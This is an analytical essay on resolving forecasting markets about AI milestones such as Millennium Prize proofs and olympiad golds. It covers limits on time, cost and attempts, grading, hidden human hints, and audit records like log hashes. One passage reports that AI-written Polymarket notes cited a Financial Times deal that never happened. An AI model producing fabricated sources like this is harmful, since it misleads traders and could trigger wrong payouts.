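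### Who gets the prize?

A question writer who relies on the Clay institute to decide authorship may have to wait years. The institute's rules require publication in an approved outlet, at least two years of scrutiny and broad acceptance among mathematicians, according to TVP World. OpenAI has also said that it does not intend to claim the Navier–Stokes prize.

The Riemann prize is still open. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated December 4, says that the institute's rules for assigning credit date from a time when computers and formal verification were much less developed, but that their principles remain valid. The update credits Alpöge with announcing that a proof "had been found" and does not specify who found it. The institute also wants mathematicians to reach a rigorous understanding of the proof, and whoever provides that could have some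 claim to credit too.

The prize would be a poor test of autonomy in any case. The institute could give Alpöge the full $1 million because he supplied the main ideas, or only because it gives prizes to people. OpenAI's agents will be just as responsible for the Navier–Stokes proof even if nobody claims the money for it.

### Grades instead of yes or no

AJama's three answers are a simple graded scale. Tony Feng and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a more detailed one in early 2026. It rates autonomy as mainly human work, collaboration, or essentially autonomous work by AI, and separately rates the result's mathematical significance from negligible to a landmark breakthrough. They also proposed publishing a card with each result that records the important exchanges between people and the AI.

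Rating autonomy and significance separately is useful because the two often differ. The Riemann proof would get the highest rating for significance but only the middle one for autonomy. Many of OpenAI's single-prompt results from October would rate higher for autonomy than for significance. A question about whether AI has "solved a major open problem by itself" combines both ratings, so a NO doesn't show which requirement wasn't met.

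The Erdős problems are more than a thousand questions that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed, ranging from easy to extremely hard. Tao's public list of AI contributions to these problems separates solutions that an AI found alone from joint work with people, and from cases where the AI searched the literature or translated an existing proof into Lean. It also has a separate category for AI solutions to problems that turned out to have an answer in the literature already. That category matters for forecasts because a problem listed as open may have a forgotten solution that was in the model's training data.

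Grades don't remove disputes about borderline cases, but they reduce how much a dispute can change the payout. People who disagree about whether Navier–Stokes was autonomous would also disagree about whether it belongs in the top grade or the middle one. Suppose a market pays 0 for human work, 50 for a collaboration and 100 for autonomous work. A one-grade disagreement moves the payout by 50, whereas in a yes-or-no market it can move it by the full 100. Grades also preserve more information, because a yes-or-no market would resolve "NO" for both the Riemann proof and a proof produced without any AI.

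The main weakness is that somebody has to assign the grades, often from the developer's own account. Interaction cards would help if they included failed prompts as well as successful ones. A card for the Riemann proof would have to condense months of conversation, and the person choosing the excerpts could make Claude's part look larger or smaller.

### Where the AI's own work begins

One objection to every clause in this section is that an AI that has read the literature can never really solve a problem by itself, because all mathematics builds on earlier human ideas. A number theorist quoted in Quanta Magazine said that the Riemann proof draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years.

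Taken literally, the objection would also deny Perelman credit for proving the Poincaré conjecture. His proof used Ricci flow, a method that Richard Hamilton had introduced and developed over two decades. Perelman turned down the $1 million prize and said that Hamilton's contribution was no smaller than his own. People still reasonably say that Perelman proved the conjecture, so using earlier published work shouldn't disqualify an AI either.

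A result from earlier in 2026 shows that an AI can produce a proof with little human guidance while still relying heavily on human mathematics. Anthropic describes a request to an unreleased version of Claude to take a real stab at the Riemann hypothesis. The model failed, but it used decades of research by mathematicians to raise the proven minimum share of zeros on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%. If that request was the only direction it got, most people would call the work autonomous.

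The objection does show that "new mathematical insights" has no clear meaning until the criteria specify a starting point. For Navier–Stokes, the natural choice is everything public on September 1, when OpenAI began. The agents could then use Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's published papers, just as Buckmaster could. Buckmaster and Alpöge released their proofs on September 7, two days after the agents had finished, so any use of their unpublished drafts would count as human help.

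Setting the cutoff for human ideas at the start of each project creates a loophole. Suppose a mathematician spends six months finding the central idea of a proof, posts it online on Monday, and on Tuesday asks an AI to complete the proof. The AI gets full credit because the idea was public before the project began. If the mathematician had typed the same idea into the prompt without posting it, the proof would not have counted as unassisted.

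The criteria could instead use the date the question opened as the cutoff. That closes the loophole but works badly for a long question like yaqubali's, which runs until 2050. A system that solved the Hodge conjecture in 2045 with a standard method from 2030 would count as relying on a "new" human insight. A moving cutoff seems better, such as allowing anything published at least a year before the run. The exact period is arbitrary, but it would stop someone from publishing an idea one day and handing it to an AI the next.

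Even a carefully chosen date does not account for the rumor that started OpenAI's effort. The rumor contained no mathematics and was partly wrong, since Buckmaster and Alpöge had solved the Euler problem with a force, not Navier–Stokes. But believing that somebody has just solved a famous problem makes it much easier to justify putting 10,000 agents on it.

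## Limits on time, cost and number of attempts

A group of about 10,000 agents produced OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof roughly 88 hours after the first of them started, soon enough to meet a four-day deadline. If all of them had worked the whole time, the total would be 880,000 agent-hours, or about 100 years of nonstop work by a single agent. The true figure is probably lower because OpenAI moved some agents onto the problem partway through, but even a tenth of that total would be ten years.

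A budget can limit four things. Clock time is how long the attempt takes from start to finish. Total computing time adds up the work of all the agents or processors, so two agents working side by side for an hour use two hours of it. Money is what the computation costs. The fourth is the number of attempts, which depends on what counts as an attempt.

Limiting time, cost or the number of attempts does little to limit the other two. A developer with a tight deadline can run more agents at once. One with little money can use a slow, cheap machine for months, and one who gets a single attempt can run the system for any length of time before it answers. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) estimates that computing and electricity for the Navier–Stokes proof cost at least $10 million, or about $11 per agent-hour. The proof would have met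 a four-day limit but not a spending limit of $1 million, the size of the prize. The number of attempts could be one or 10,000, depending on whether the group of agents counts as a single system.

Clock time can also make an AI look less efficient than it is. *Hurtling through 2026* notes that Claude Fable's 50 hours on Pokémon FireRed is close to what a ten-year-old would need. The post estimates that a child's brain performs very roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second and that a leading model performs 4 × 10¹¹ per token. On those figures, Fable would have to process about 450 million tokens to use as much computation as the child does in 50 hours.

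### The students' clock and unlimited computers

The Manifold user jack's question *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad (IMO)* gave an AI 4.5 hours for each of the two sets of three problems in the 2025 contest, the same as the students, and put no other limit on its computing resources. This in effect allowed the time machine from Tao's list, because an AI could use more computing to do more work in the same 4.5 hours.

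The trader pietrokc pointed out that students get one chance at each question, and hoped that an AI wouldn't earn points for the best of several answers. Another trader disagreed, saying that a model could have "pass@10^9", or a billion tries, at a formal proof, because the goal was to solve the problem, however inefficiently. The same trader would allow only one try at a proof in ordinary language, since nobody would read and grade ten.

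It makes sense to treat the two cases differently, less for efficiency than because Lean can reject a bad proof without knowing the official solution. Failed formal proofs are therefore scratch work, and the system submits only one answer. With proofs in ordinary language, the system has to judge its own drafts and may misjudge them. If it could submit ten and keep the best score, the graders would be doing part of its work by picking its best draft. The time limit still applies to formal proofs. To check a billion of them in 4.5 hours, a system would have to check about 62,000 per second.

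Traders also worried that a developer could try many versions of a system until one succeeded by chance. jack replied that the whole collection of versions would then be the winning system, provided that people didn't choose the changes after seeing the problems and that the time spent on earlier versions counted. A developer who tries 20 versions for 4.5 hours each would break jack's rule by running them one after another, which takes 90 hours, but would pass by running them side by side with the same amount of computation. The result therefore depends on how many machines the developer has.

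### AlphaProof's three days

jack wanted the criteria to accept a result like the one Google DeepMind had announced the previous summer, as long as it met the time limit. In Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), two systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of the six problems from that year's contest. They scored 28 points out of 42, one short of gold. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem within 19 seconds of receiving it in formal language. But some of AlphaProof's solutions took up to three days.

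Some people thought time was just an excuse to reject the result, because the work looked easy to divide among more computers. Three days is 16 times as long as a 4.5-hour session, so 16 times as many machines might have been enough if the work divided perfectly. It probably didn't, because AlphaProof kept training during the contest on variations of the problems that it had generated itself, and later rounds of training build on earlier ones. In any case, Google DeepMind did not use that many more machines. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*, the later paper on AlphaProof, acknowledges that the score took "multi-day computation".

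A second objection was that AlphaProof may have received a hint. People had translated the problems into formal language by hand, and a Manifold commenter named Balasar noticed that the published Lean version of Problem 6 contained the answer, 2. The task is to find the smallest number *c* such that, for every function *f* of a certain type, *f*(*r*) + *f*(−*r*) takes at most *c* different values. If the translators had put the 2 there, they would have done part of the problem for AlphaProof.

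Humans apparently hadn't given AlphaProof the answer. The mathematician Timothy Gowers, one of the two people who scored the solutions, explained that nobody had told the program what to prove. It generated several hundred guesses, ruled out many with simple counterexamples, and then worked on a short list. A forecaster who had repeated Balasar's objection then marked it as probably retracted. Google DeepMind also says AlphaProof determined the answers itself, so the 2 was presumably added to the theorem afterward.

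The time limit ruled out AI for only one more year. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) announced Google DeepMind's result at the next olympiad. The software developer Simon Willison pointed out that a single model had achieved it within the allotted time.

### Fifty submissions from ten thousand programs

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is a programming contest for high-school students, with six problems worth 100 points each. Contestants may submit up to 50 programs per problem and get limited feedback on each one, such as "correct answer" or "time limit exceeded".

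OpenAI built a system called o1-ioi for the 2024 contest and gave it the same ten hours and 50 submissions as the students. According to OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), the system wrote 10,000 candidate programs for each subtask, a part of a problem that earns points separately. It ran them on 256 model-generated test inputs, grouped the programs that gave identical outputs, ranked the groups, and submitted the most promising programs. This earned 213 points, around the middle of the field. Submitting 50 programs at random would have earned 156 on average.

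OpenAI then raised the limit to 10,000 submissions per problem and dropped the selection step. The score rose to 362.14, just above the gold-medal cut-off of about 360. The candidates therefore probably already included programs good enough for gold, but o1-ioi had failed to select them. A limit on submissions tests how well a system selects from its own programs. Without the limit, selection is left to the contest's hidden tests, which no contestant can access.

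A later model, o3, scored 395.64 on the same problems with 50 submissions. It wrote 1,024 programs per problem, and OpenAI submitted the 50 that had taken the most computation. This selection procedure was far simpler than the one used for o1-ioi, but o3 still wrote about 20 programs for each one submitted.

Newer systems have also used large amounts of computation under the same cap. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, won gold on the 2025 problems with a publicly downloadable model by generating many programs and submitting a selection of them. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports 439.28 points on those problems with up to 2,000 generations and 507.66 with up to 5,000, so the extra computation added about 68 points.

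A contest can also penalize failed attempts. In the International Collegiate Programming Contest, each wrong submission on a problem that a team eventually solves adds 20 minutes to its time, according to *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026). *Nemotron-Cascade 2* solved 10 of the 12 problems from the 2025 final, eight of them within 100 submissions. A human team that solved a problem on its hundredth try would have received 33 hours of penalties for it in a five-hour contest. The penalties only rank teams that have solved the same number of problems, but few people would consider solving a problem after that many attempts equivalent to solving it in a few.

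### How o3's score settled a question

Metaculus' *When will an AI win a Gold Medal in the International Olympiad* (2022), question 12467, asked when an AI would first achieve a gold-medal performance in informatics. It allowed 50 submissions per problem and five hours for each set of three problems, with no other limit on computation. The test had to be the "most current" olympiad when the AI achieved the result. Metaculus resolved the question to February 3, 2025, apparently the date of OpenAI's paper.

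This also settled Manifold's market *Will an AI win a gold medal on the IOI* before 2026, whose rules tied its resolution to Metaculus. It resolved YES on April 18.

The resolution fits the "most current" clause well. o3 took the 2024 test, which was still the latest in February because the 2025 contest was months away. If 2024 counted as a "previous year" by then, no AI could qualify between New Year and the summer. The criteria also required that the AI had not seen the problems. OpenAI says that the contest took place after o3's training cut-off and that a search of the training data found none of the problems.

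Two other conditions are harder to check. OpenAI says it strictly followed the official rules with o3, but the only rule it specifies is the 50-submission limit. The main text gives ten hours for o1-ioi but no clock time for o3.

The date is also uncertain. The question depended on when an AI competed well enough, which may be earlier than when its developer published the result. An earlier Manifold market, *Will an AI win a gold medal on the IOI* before 2025, had 245 traders and resolved NO on January 1. A commenter there explained that the evaluation date was what mattered. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, and its paper doesn't give the date of the olympiad test. If OpenAI ran the test that month, the earlier market should have resolved YES.

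None of the visible comments on the "before 2026" market objects to the resolution. Traders had argued about the criteria earlier, on the "before 2025" market. JonathanMannhart asked whether an AI had to take part in the actual contest, and was told that "competes" meant being tested under equivalent conditions. Lorec asked whether a gold medal won by a method described in a post on X would count. The reply was that the olympiad allows only 50 submissions per problem, a limit that o1-ioi exceeded when it scored 362.

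### Limits in dollars and limits in wages

The ARC Prize Foundation's testing policy caps the cost of its official evaluations at $10,000 per run, at retail prices, and the foundation uses one run instead of an average. Outside developers who want the foundation to verify their scores face the same cap, and their code must finish within 12 hours. The time limit does little to restrict computation, because the code may send work to outside computing providers. The policy also sets no limit on the cost of training, so a model that cost a billion dollars to train could still qualify if its test run stayed within the cap.

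The foundation's prize competition is much stricter. ARC Prize (2025) gave each entry about $50 of computing and no internet access. The grand prize required 85% accuracy at around $2.50 per task. The best entry reached 24% at $0.20 per task, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Scoring in the 2026 competition also fixes the number of attempts at two answers per test input, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*.

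A cost ceiling can also depend on human wages, as in the SWE-bench market based on AI Digest's survey. Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* applied the same rule to a set of very hard math problems. At the end of 2024, o3 had scored about 25%, but OpenAI hadn't published the cost. The trader Eric Neyman asked how the market would resolve if it closed that day.

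Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the survey, had to guess the costs for both o3 and human mathematicians. He put o3 at $20 per problem to score 8% and $10,000 per problem to score 25%, and humans at $200 and $1,000 for the same scores. By these guesses, o3 cost a tenth as much as humans at 8% and ten times as much at 25%. If scores rise linearly with the logarithm of cost, the two costs are equal about halfway between, at roughly 16%, which is the highest score o3 could reach without costing more than a human.

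Lifland then decided he had probably misread a remark about o3's costs, and changed the AI figures to $7 and $1,200. The lines now crossed at about 24%, which raised the estimate by half without any new test of the model. Neyman's own guess had been 5–10%.

The number of attempts also mattered in the survey *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025), which did not count o3's 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified because it was the best of five tries. The best of many tries did count on RE-Bench, a set of seven open-ended machine-learning research problems from the evaluation group METR. Manifold's *What will be the best normalized score achieved on the original 7* explains that this was because the human experts could also see their scores as they worked.

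### Time budgets and first runs

The time limit in a question about RE-Bench can determine whether AI agents or human experts score higher. METR's *AI R&D Evaluation Report* found that the best agents scored four times as high as the experts when both had two hours in total, but that the experts narrowly outscored the agents when both had eight. Metaculus' *When will an AI achieve an score of 1.5 or higher* (2025) accepts any time budget between 8 and 32 hours, so it excludes the shorter tests on which agents first overtook humans.

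Two results can still use the same total time but differ greatly in the number and length of attempts. Binksmith and colleagues list a score of 0.61 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from the best of 128 half-hour attempts on each problem, or 64 hours per problem. The highest human score on their list is 1.27, from the best of eight attempts of eight hours each, which is also 64 hours. Claude's attempts cost about $1,300 and the humans' about $10,000.

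Manifold's *Will AI outperform the best human expert on machine learning R&D?* later used that human score as its target. It requires more than 1.27, so an AI has to beat the best of eight tries rather than a typical expert, who scored 0.66 in eight hours. The same problem affects math tests. In Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?*, human performance on a selection of problems rises to about 35% if a correct answer from any of eight teams counts, but the AI in that comparison got one try.

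Metaculus' *When will an AI agent be able to win Portal 2* (2024) requires the agent to win the puzzle game "on its first run", which rules out the repeated restarts that Sketchy's Pokémon market allowed. But Portal 2 sends a player who dies back to a recent checkpoint, so a single run can include hundreds of failed tries at the same room. The headline also doesn't limit how long the run can take. The first Claude model to beat Pokémon Red needed about 112,000 steps over several months, and a run that long could still count as a first run.

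| Question or policy | Clock time | Total computing | Money | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| jack's math olympiad market | 4.5 hours per set of three | Unlimited | Not stated | Not stated |
| Metaculus, informatics olympiad | 5 hours per set of three | Unlimited | Not stated | 50 submissions per problem |
| FrontierMath market | Not stated | Limited only through cost | A human's wages for the task | One answer |
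| RE-Bench market | Not stated | Limited only through cost | A human's wages for the task | Best of many allowed |
| ARC Prize, verified submissions | 12 hours | Limited only through cost, and unlimited for training | $10,000 | One run |

### Whether the limits are worth having

Limits are most justified when a question is about ordinary work. A company won't replace an engineer with an agent that costs five times as much, so a score achieved at that price is weak evidence about jobs. Limits also make results comparable. Without them, a higher score may only mean that a richer developer ran the test, and the answer to a question about what AI can do depends partly on how much developers are willing to spend.

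But progress can quickly make a limit irrelevant. Neyman and Lifland's estimates for o3 ranged from 5% to 24%, and a year later the FrontierMath question resolved at 40.7%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* In informatics, OpenAI went from 10,000 submissions to 50 in less than a year. Such limits can easily decide a question that closes in six months but hardly matter for one that runs until 2050.

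A fixed spending limit also becomes looser as prices fall. If the price of computation halves, ARC Prize's $10,000 buys twice as much, and scores can rise under the same rule even if the models haven't improved. A limit on total computation would avoid this, but outsiders can rarely see how much computation a company's model uses, while they can look up its prices. A wage ceiling also becomes easier to meet each year because wages change more slowly than AI prices, but this is arguably appropriate, since the agent has become cheaper than a human worker.

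The economic argument is much weaker for a mathematical proof. Nobody needs to prove the same theorem twice, so it matters little whether the method is cheap enough to repeat. A wage ceiling is also hard to apply to an open problem because no human has finished the task. If each of OpenAI's 880,000 agent-hours replaced an hour of a mathematician's time, the work would have taken one person about 440 working years, and $10 million would be much less than the wages for that time. But Buckmaster and Alpöge had come fairly close in about a year with the help of AI. If they would have finished in another year, their salaries would have cost far less than $10 million, and the proof would exceed the wage ceiling.

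## Who decides that the task was done, and done without help

A limit on cost or attempts is useful only if somebody can check whether the developer kept to it. A resolver therefore has to check both that the result is correct and that the developer met the question's conditions in getting it. Good evidence that the result is correct can be worthless for checking the conditions. When Lean accepted the 17 million lines of code behind the Riemann proof, that settled whether the theorem was true. It didn't show who wrote the code, because Lean would have accepted the same code from Claude alone, Alpöge alone or a group of number theorists.

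Anyone can check a proof years later from its text alone, but evidence of human help is mostly in the developer's records and may disappear if nobody saves it.

### Two gold-medal scores in July 2025

OpenAI announced its result from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad on July 19. It said an unreleased model had worked in two sessions of 4.5 hours, without tools or internet access, and had written its proofs in ordinary language. OpenAI chose three former olympiad medalists, who graded each proof independently and then agreed on the scores. The model solved five of the six problems and got 35 points out of 42.

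Google DeepMind (2025) announced the same score two days later and described its results as "officially graded and certified by IMO coordinators", using the same criteria as for the students. Coordinators mark the students' work at the olympiad.

Evan Chen, who has worked as an IMO coordinator, explains that coordinators first try the problem themselves and then draft a marking scheme, which once took nearly a whole day. They have to guess which approaches students will take, because they can't see the papers beforehand. According to *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator*, a post on the forum LessWrong, they then agree on the marks with the team leaders and with each other, so that similar answers get similar scores.

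The marking schemes are confidential, so OpenAI's three graders presumably had to work without them. Myers and Buzzard (2025) discussed this problem on a Lean message board in late June. Myers thought developers who wanted an independent assessment should already have asked the organizers for coordinators to mark their answers. OpenAI later said the organizers had invited it only to a Lean version of the contest, and that it had declined.

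Jackson (2025) reported in *Did OpenAI Win Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad?* that a Google DeepMind researcher and a former chief technology officer of OpenAI had questioned the score. The researcher worked for OpenAI's main rival in the contest, but the concern was reasonable. OpenAI's score was exactly the cut-off for gold, 35, so it would have missed gold if an official marker had taken off one point.

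However, a marking scheme matters most for incomplete answers, and OpenAI published its proofs, so readers could check the mathematics without trusting OpenAI's choice of graders. A LessWrong commenter who read both companies' solutions to Problems 1, 4 and 5 thought they would most likely all get full marks, although OpenAI's answer to Problem 4 kept returning to the same points.

The official certification also had critics. The blog post *IMO 2025*, whose author had helped with the grading, called claims of official grading "misrepresentations at best". It distinguished consulting a couple of coordinators from going through a process that everyone in charge had endorsed. The LessWrong coordinator described company representatives carrying laptops around the closing party and asking coordinators to mark answers on the spot. There were no agreed rules for AI entrants. Neither writer named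 a company, and the complaint probably applies less to Google DeepMind, since the olympiad's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed its 35 points.

But Dolinar had also said that the olympiad could not validate the companies' methods, Scientific American reported, so he could confirm Google DeepMind's score but not how the company got it. The official grading was therefore stronger evidence than OpenAI's grading that the proofs were correct, but it did no more to show that the model had worked alone.

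The prompts would have helped show whether the models were given hints, but neither company had published them. A LessWrong commenter said that if the prompt for Problem 4 contained the number 6 anywhere, that would basically be cheating. Problem 4 asks for every possible starting value of a certain sequence, and all of them are multiples of 6. A model given this hint could write a perfect proof, and no grader could tell from the proof that the model had received the hint.

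### Christiano concedes a bet

The olympiad result also settled a bet between Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano, in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, put the chance that an AI would win gold by 2025 at 8%, while Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more. They bet credibility, measured in bits, instead of money. A gold medal would earn Yudkowsky log₂(0.16/0.08), or one bit. If no AI won gold, Christiano would earn only log₂(0.92/0.84), or about an eighth of a bit.

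The Manifold user Austin opened *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* to let others bet on the outcome. The market would resolve YES if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded, a rule that favored YES. Austin confirmed that the rule would apply even if the other man disagreed, but said he would first wait for the two to confer.

A trader asked Austin what would happen if people widely believed an AI had won gold, but neither man commented and nobody knew how long it had taken, how many attempts it had made or exactly what procedure its developers had used. Austin thought this very unlikely. If the two were unsure about the time limit, he would probably wait for more information.

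Shortly before the contest, Christiano explained in a comment on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* how he would judge the outcome. He expected companies to grade their own answers and would accept their conclusions if they looked defensible. Only complete solutions would count. By the first day of the contest, the software had to be written, the computers built, and the settings for the attempt chosen.

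He also said that if a company would not disclose how long its system had run, and the design seemed to benefit from a lot of computation, he would assume the system had taken too long. If the company didn't say whether anyone had adjusted the system after a failure, he would assume nobody had, as long as the attempt came within a week of the olympiad and there was no clear evidence otherwise. After a longer delay he would be more suspicious, because a company whose system was ready had no reason to wait.

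It makes sense to treat silence about running time differently from silence about human help. A company can report a running time in one sentence, so its failure to do so is suspicious. Proving that none of its engineers had changed a setting would be much harder. Christiano explained how he would handle a missing time. Suppose a system solved one problem almost at once and another in three hours, and its developers didn't say how long it had spent on the third. He would assume that it had divided its time equally between the last two. Each would then have had only two and a quarter hours by the end of the four-and-a-half-hour session, so the three-hour solution would come too late.

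He banned companies from making a hundred attempts and reporting the best, but did not say what he would assume if a company never disclosed how many attempts it made. The number of attempts was one of the main things outsiders didn't know about OpenAI's result.

The price on Austin's market jumped to 93% after OpenAI's announcement. One LessWrong commenter thought the result did not yet meet the standards of the bet but was very close. Another later reported that the market had resolved YES, "with Paul confirming". Christiano had a reason to look for flaws in the result, so his concession is stronger evidence than a claim of victory from Yudkowsky would have been. But he had to rely on the companies' accounts of how they had run their systems.

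The outcome is easy to misread because a second version of *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* shows N/A. This was a sweepstakes version, which Manifold used to offer for some markets so that traders could win cash. Manifold annulled it in December 2024 after deciding that the criteria were not good enough and that it had converted the market in haste. That was seven months before the contest, so the N/A had nothing to do with OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

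### Opposite answers about the same medal

Polymarket's 2025 question asked whether "any AI" would get a gold medal at the olympiad by the end of the year. It named two sources, the IMO Grand Challenge and the AIMO Prize, and either was enough to show this. According to Struct, a site that tracks Polymarket trades, 929 traders exchanged about $1 million on the question, and the last YES shares sold for 0.1 cents. Traders were treating NO as almost certain, although two companies had announced gold-medal scores months earlier.

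The reason is in the named sources' rules. The Grand Challenge, a proposal by AI researchers and mathematicians, required developers to make a system open source before the first day of the olympiad. The AIMO Prize is a fund for publicly shared models. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had used unreleased systems, so neither could qualify under these rules, whatever its score. The headline did not mention that systems had to be public, so a trader who read only the headline would have lost money.

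Kalshi's *AI wins IMO gold medal this year?* relied on almost the same sources: the Grand Challenge's committee and XTX Markets, the trading firm that funds the AIMO Prize. Its rule joined them with "and", so read literally, it required both to confirm the result. That is stricter than Polymarket's rule, and it also points to a NO resolution.

When Polymarket opened *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026?* in November 2025, it reused a rule whose effect traders had already seen. In July 2026, the olympiad's organizers graded AI answers and gave some of them perfect scores. In August, traders still put the chance of a YES at only 15% to 22%.

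Floris van Doorn addressed this problem in Manifold's *What years will AI win IMO bronze (or higher)?* He would defer to a neutral party, such as the AIMO Prize, if one judged the AI's performance. Otherwise he would decide himself, and he promised not to bet.

After Google DeepMind's silver-level score in 2024, van Doorn wrote that there was clearly not going to be an official ruling. He closed the market for a few days, argued for NO because AlphaProof had needed three days, and asked the main YES holders for counterarguments. He accepted that more computers might have finished in time, but reasonably thought that the company had already used a great many and would have been glad to say it had met the limit. He also noted that its employees spoke of "silver-level performance" rather than winning a medal, which is weaker evidence because companies choose such phrases for many reasons. The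 rule about computing time became part of the market's description only on January 1, 2025, months after the contest. He resolved 2024 NO and 2025 YES.

| Question | Who or what decided | Outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austin's market | Christiano or Yudkowsky | YES | Christiano conceded |
| Its sweepstakes version | Manifold | N/A, before the contest | Criteria too vague for cash prizes |
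| Polymarket, 2025 | IMO Grand Challenge or AIMO Prize | Last trades imply NO | Neither source recognized a winner |
| Kalshi, 2025 | Grand Challenge committee and XTX Markets | Literal reading points to NO | Needed confirmation from both |
| Van Doorn's market, 2024 | Van Doorn, without a neutral ruling | NO | Three days of computing |
| Van Doorn's market, 2025 | A neutral party, otherwise van Doorn | YES | Score well above bronze |

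### Knowledge, independence and access

A resolver needs to understand the task, have no stake in the answer, and have access to the evidence. None of the usual resolvers does well on all three.

Question creators vary the most. Sketchy studied the Pokémon scaffolding for weeks before ruling on it. The creator of Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on this Olympiad* was new to the site and had to ask other users how to resolve one answer without closing the rest. Creators can promise not to bet, as van Doorn did, but they usually see only what the developer has published.

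The developer knows by far the most about a run and has the strongest reason to describe it favorably, but resolvers often rely on its account anyway. Metaculus resolved its informatics question to a specific date, apparently that of OpenAI's own paper. Before the 2025 olympiad, a trader on Manifold warned that outsiders would "just be taking the AI developer's word for it". The developer's account can mislead even if nobody lies, because a first description of a run may leave out much of the guidance, as Buckmaster says OpenAI's did for Navier–Stokes.

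A named institution is usually knowledgeable and fairly independent, but it has no obligation to answer the forecasters' question. The IMO Grand Challenge and the AIMO Prize had their own rules. The olympiad's organizers examined the AI answers, but they could certify only what they had seen. A question that names an institution should therefore depend on something the institution already does.

An expert panel can be set up for the question instead. In 2019, forecasters created an AI Forecasting Resolution Council, a small group with technical knowledge of AI that could rule on questions that are hard to define precisely in advance. A panel like this would still need to see the prompt, but it could then judge whether the prompt contained a mathematical idea, which an administrator with 15 minutes probably could not.

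The $1,000 bet on AI research has the same difficulty. Its criteria call for three judges, but only one had been named by March 2026, so traders were forecasting the opinions of two unknown people. The judges will also have to decide how much human help went into each of 20 papers. The papers' authors are not part of the bet and have no particular reason to share months of conversations with an agent. If they refuse, the judges will have to guess from the finished papers.

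Some disputed Polymarket questions go to a much less suitable group, anonymous crypto traders who decide outcomes in an online chatroom, according to Bloomberg Law's *Millions on Polymarket Decided by Anonymous Crypto Holders* (2025). They may be able to settle whether an election took place, but a forecaster can't find out whether they understand Lean or have bet on the answer.

One clear advantage of AI resolvers is that they can read enormous records. A volunteer is unlikely to go through all 112,000 steps of a Pokémon run looking for human messages, but a language model could do so cheaply and list all the messages for a person to check. Letting a model find its own evidence would be riskier. Columbia Journalism Review's *Polymarket's AI Is Feeding Users Fabricated Information* examined the AI-written notes that Polymarket displays beside its markets. According to one note, the Financial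 Times had reported a deal between the United States and Iran. The link led to a site in a pro-Russian influence network, and there had been no deal.

Those notes only inform traders, but an AI resolver that made the same mistake could pay out on the basis of a press release that never existed. Giving the model a fixed set of documents would reduce this risk. However, the model would still not be independent if its developer was also the company whose claim was in dispute, and text in a log could still mislead it. A sensible arrangement would be for the AI to find the relevant passages and for a person to make the ruling.

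### Records that could reveal help

The olympiads have begun to set rules for AI entrants. NDTV reports that in 2026, companies received the mathematics problems only after the students had finished, had to submit answers within a time limit, and sent them to the organizers for grading. RedNote said the rules prohibited human intervention during the test. IOI's *IC 2026 Feb Minutes* (2026) mention plans to discuss an AI competition at that year's informatics olympiad "in a more proper and formal way than in 2025". The International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence launched a separate track for AI models, which IOAI (2026) describes as a way to protect the independence of the student contest.

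These arrangements deal with most of the complaints about grading in 2025, but they do less about help. Someone still has to find out whether the companies obeyed the ban on intervention. The time limit makes cheating harder but not impossible. Seven of the 666 students in Shanghai got full marks, so a few very strong people could have solved the problems in the time available. It is hard to believe that a large company would pay people to write the whole exam, but a short hint from an employee would be much easier to hide.

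A full log is the most direct evidence. It should contain every message to the system, every restart and every change to the prompts or code, with times, and it should cover failed runs as well as the successful one. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the proofs their runs produced, which are a small part of such a log. The developer keeps the log and could edit it, but publishing a *hash* of it at regular intervals would make that harder. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if the file changes at all. If the log no longer matches the published hashes, somebody has altered it. Hashes can't reveal a hint that nobody recorded, however.

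The same method works for frozen code. A company could publish a hash of its prompts and scaffolding the day before an exam and release the files afterward. Anyone could then confirm that the prompt used for Problem 4 was written before the exam. This would have answered Christiano's question about whether a company had adjusted its system, without his having to give anyone the benefit of the doubt. The method works less well for the model itself, because a company that wants to keep its model secret can publish a hash but not the file. An auditor would have to compare the two in private.

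Neither record shows how many other attempts there were. Advance registration is meant to show this by having each developer tell an outside body, before the test, which systems it will enter and how many times it will run them. The LessWrong coordinator pointed out that the olympiad publishes a student's mark even if it is zero. If organizers did the same for every AI system that received the problems, a company could no longer withdraw quietly after a bad result. It could still practice in private on other problems, but students do that too.

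A public stream is harder to edit than a log because people watch it as it happens. Viewers of Gemini's Pokémon runs noticed interventions that a summary might have left out, including two small code changes in a run that was supposed to have none. But they saw mainly the game and the model's messages, so they depended on Joel Zhang to explain what he had changed in the software. Zhang was unusually open about it. AI companies would probably refuse to stream a model's private reasoning, since rivals could use it to train their own models.

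An outsider who can run the system again doesn't have to trust any record of the first run. Lovre's olympiad market required something close to this, since people outside the company had to produce the gold-medal solutions. A successful rerun on new problems, with nobody from the company involved, is about the best evidence of unassisted work a resolver could get. A failed rerun is harder to interpret, because a system that succeeds 20% of the time will fail three reruns in a row about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 51%), even if the original result was honest.

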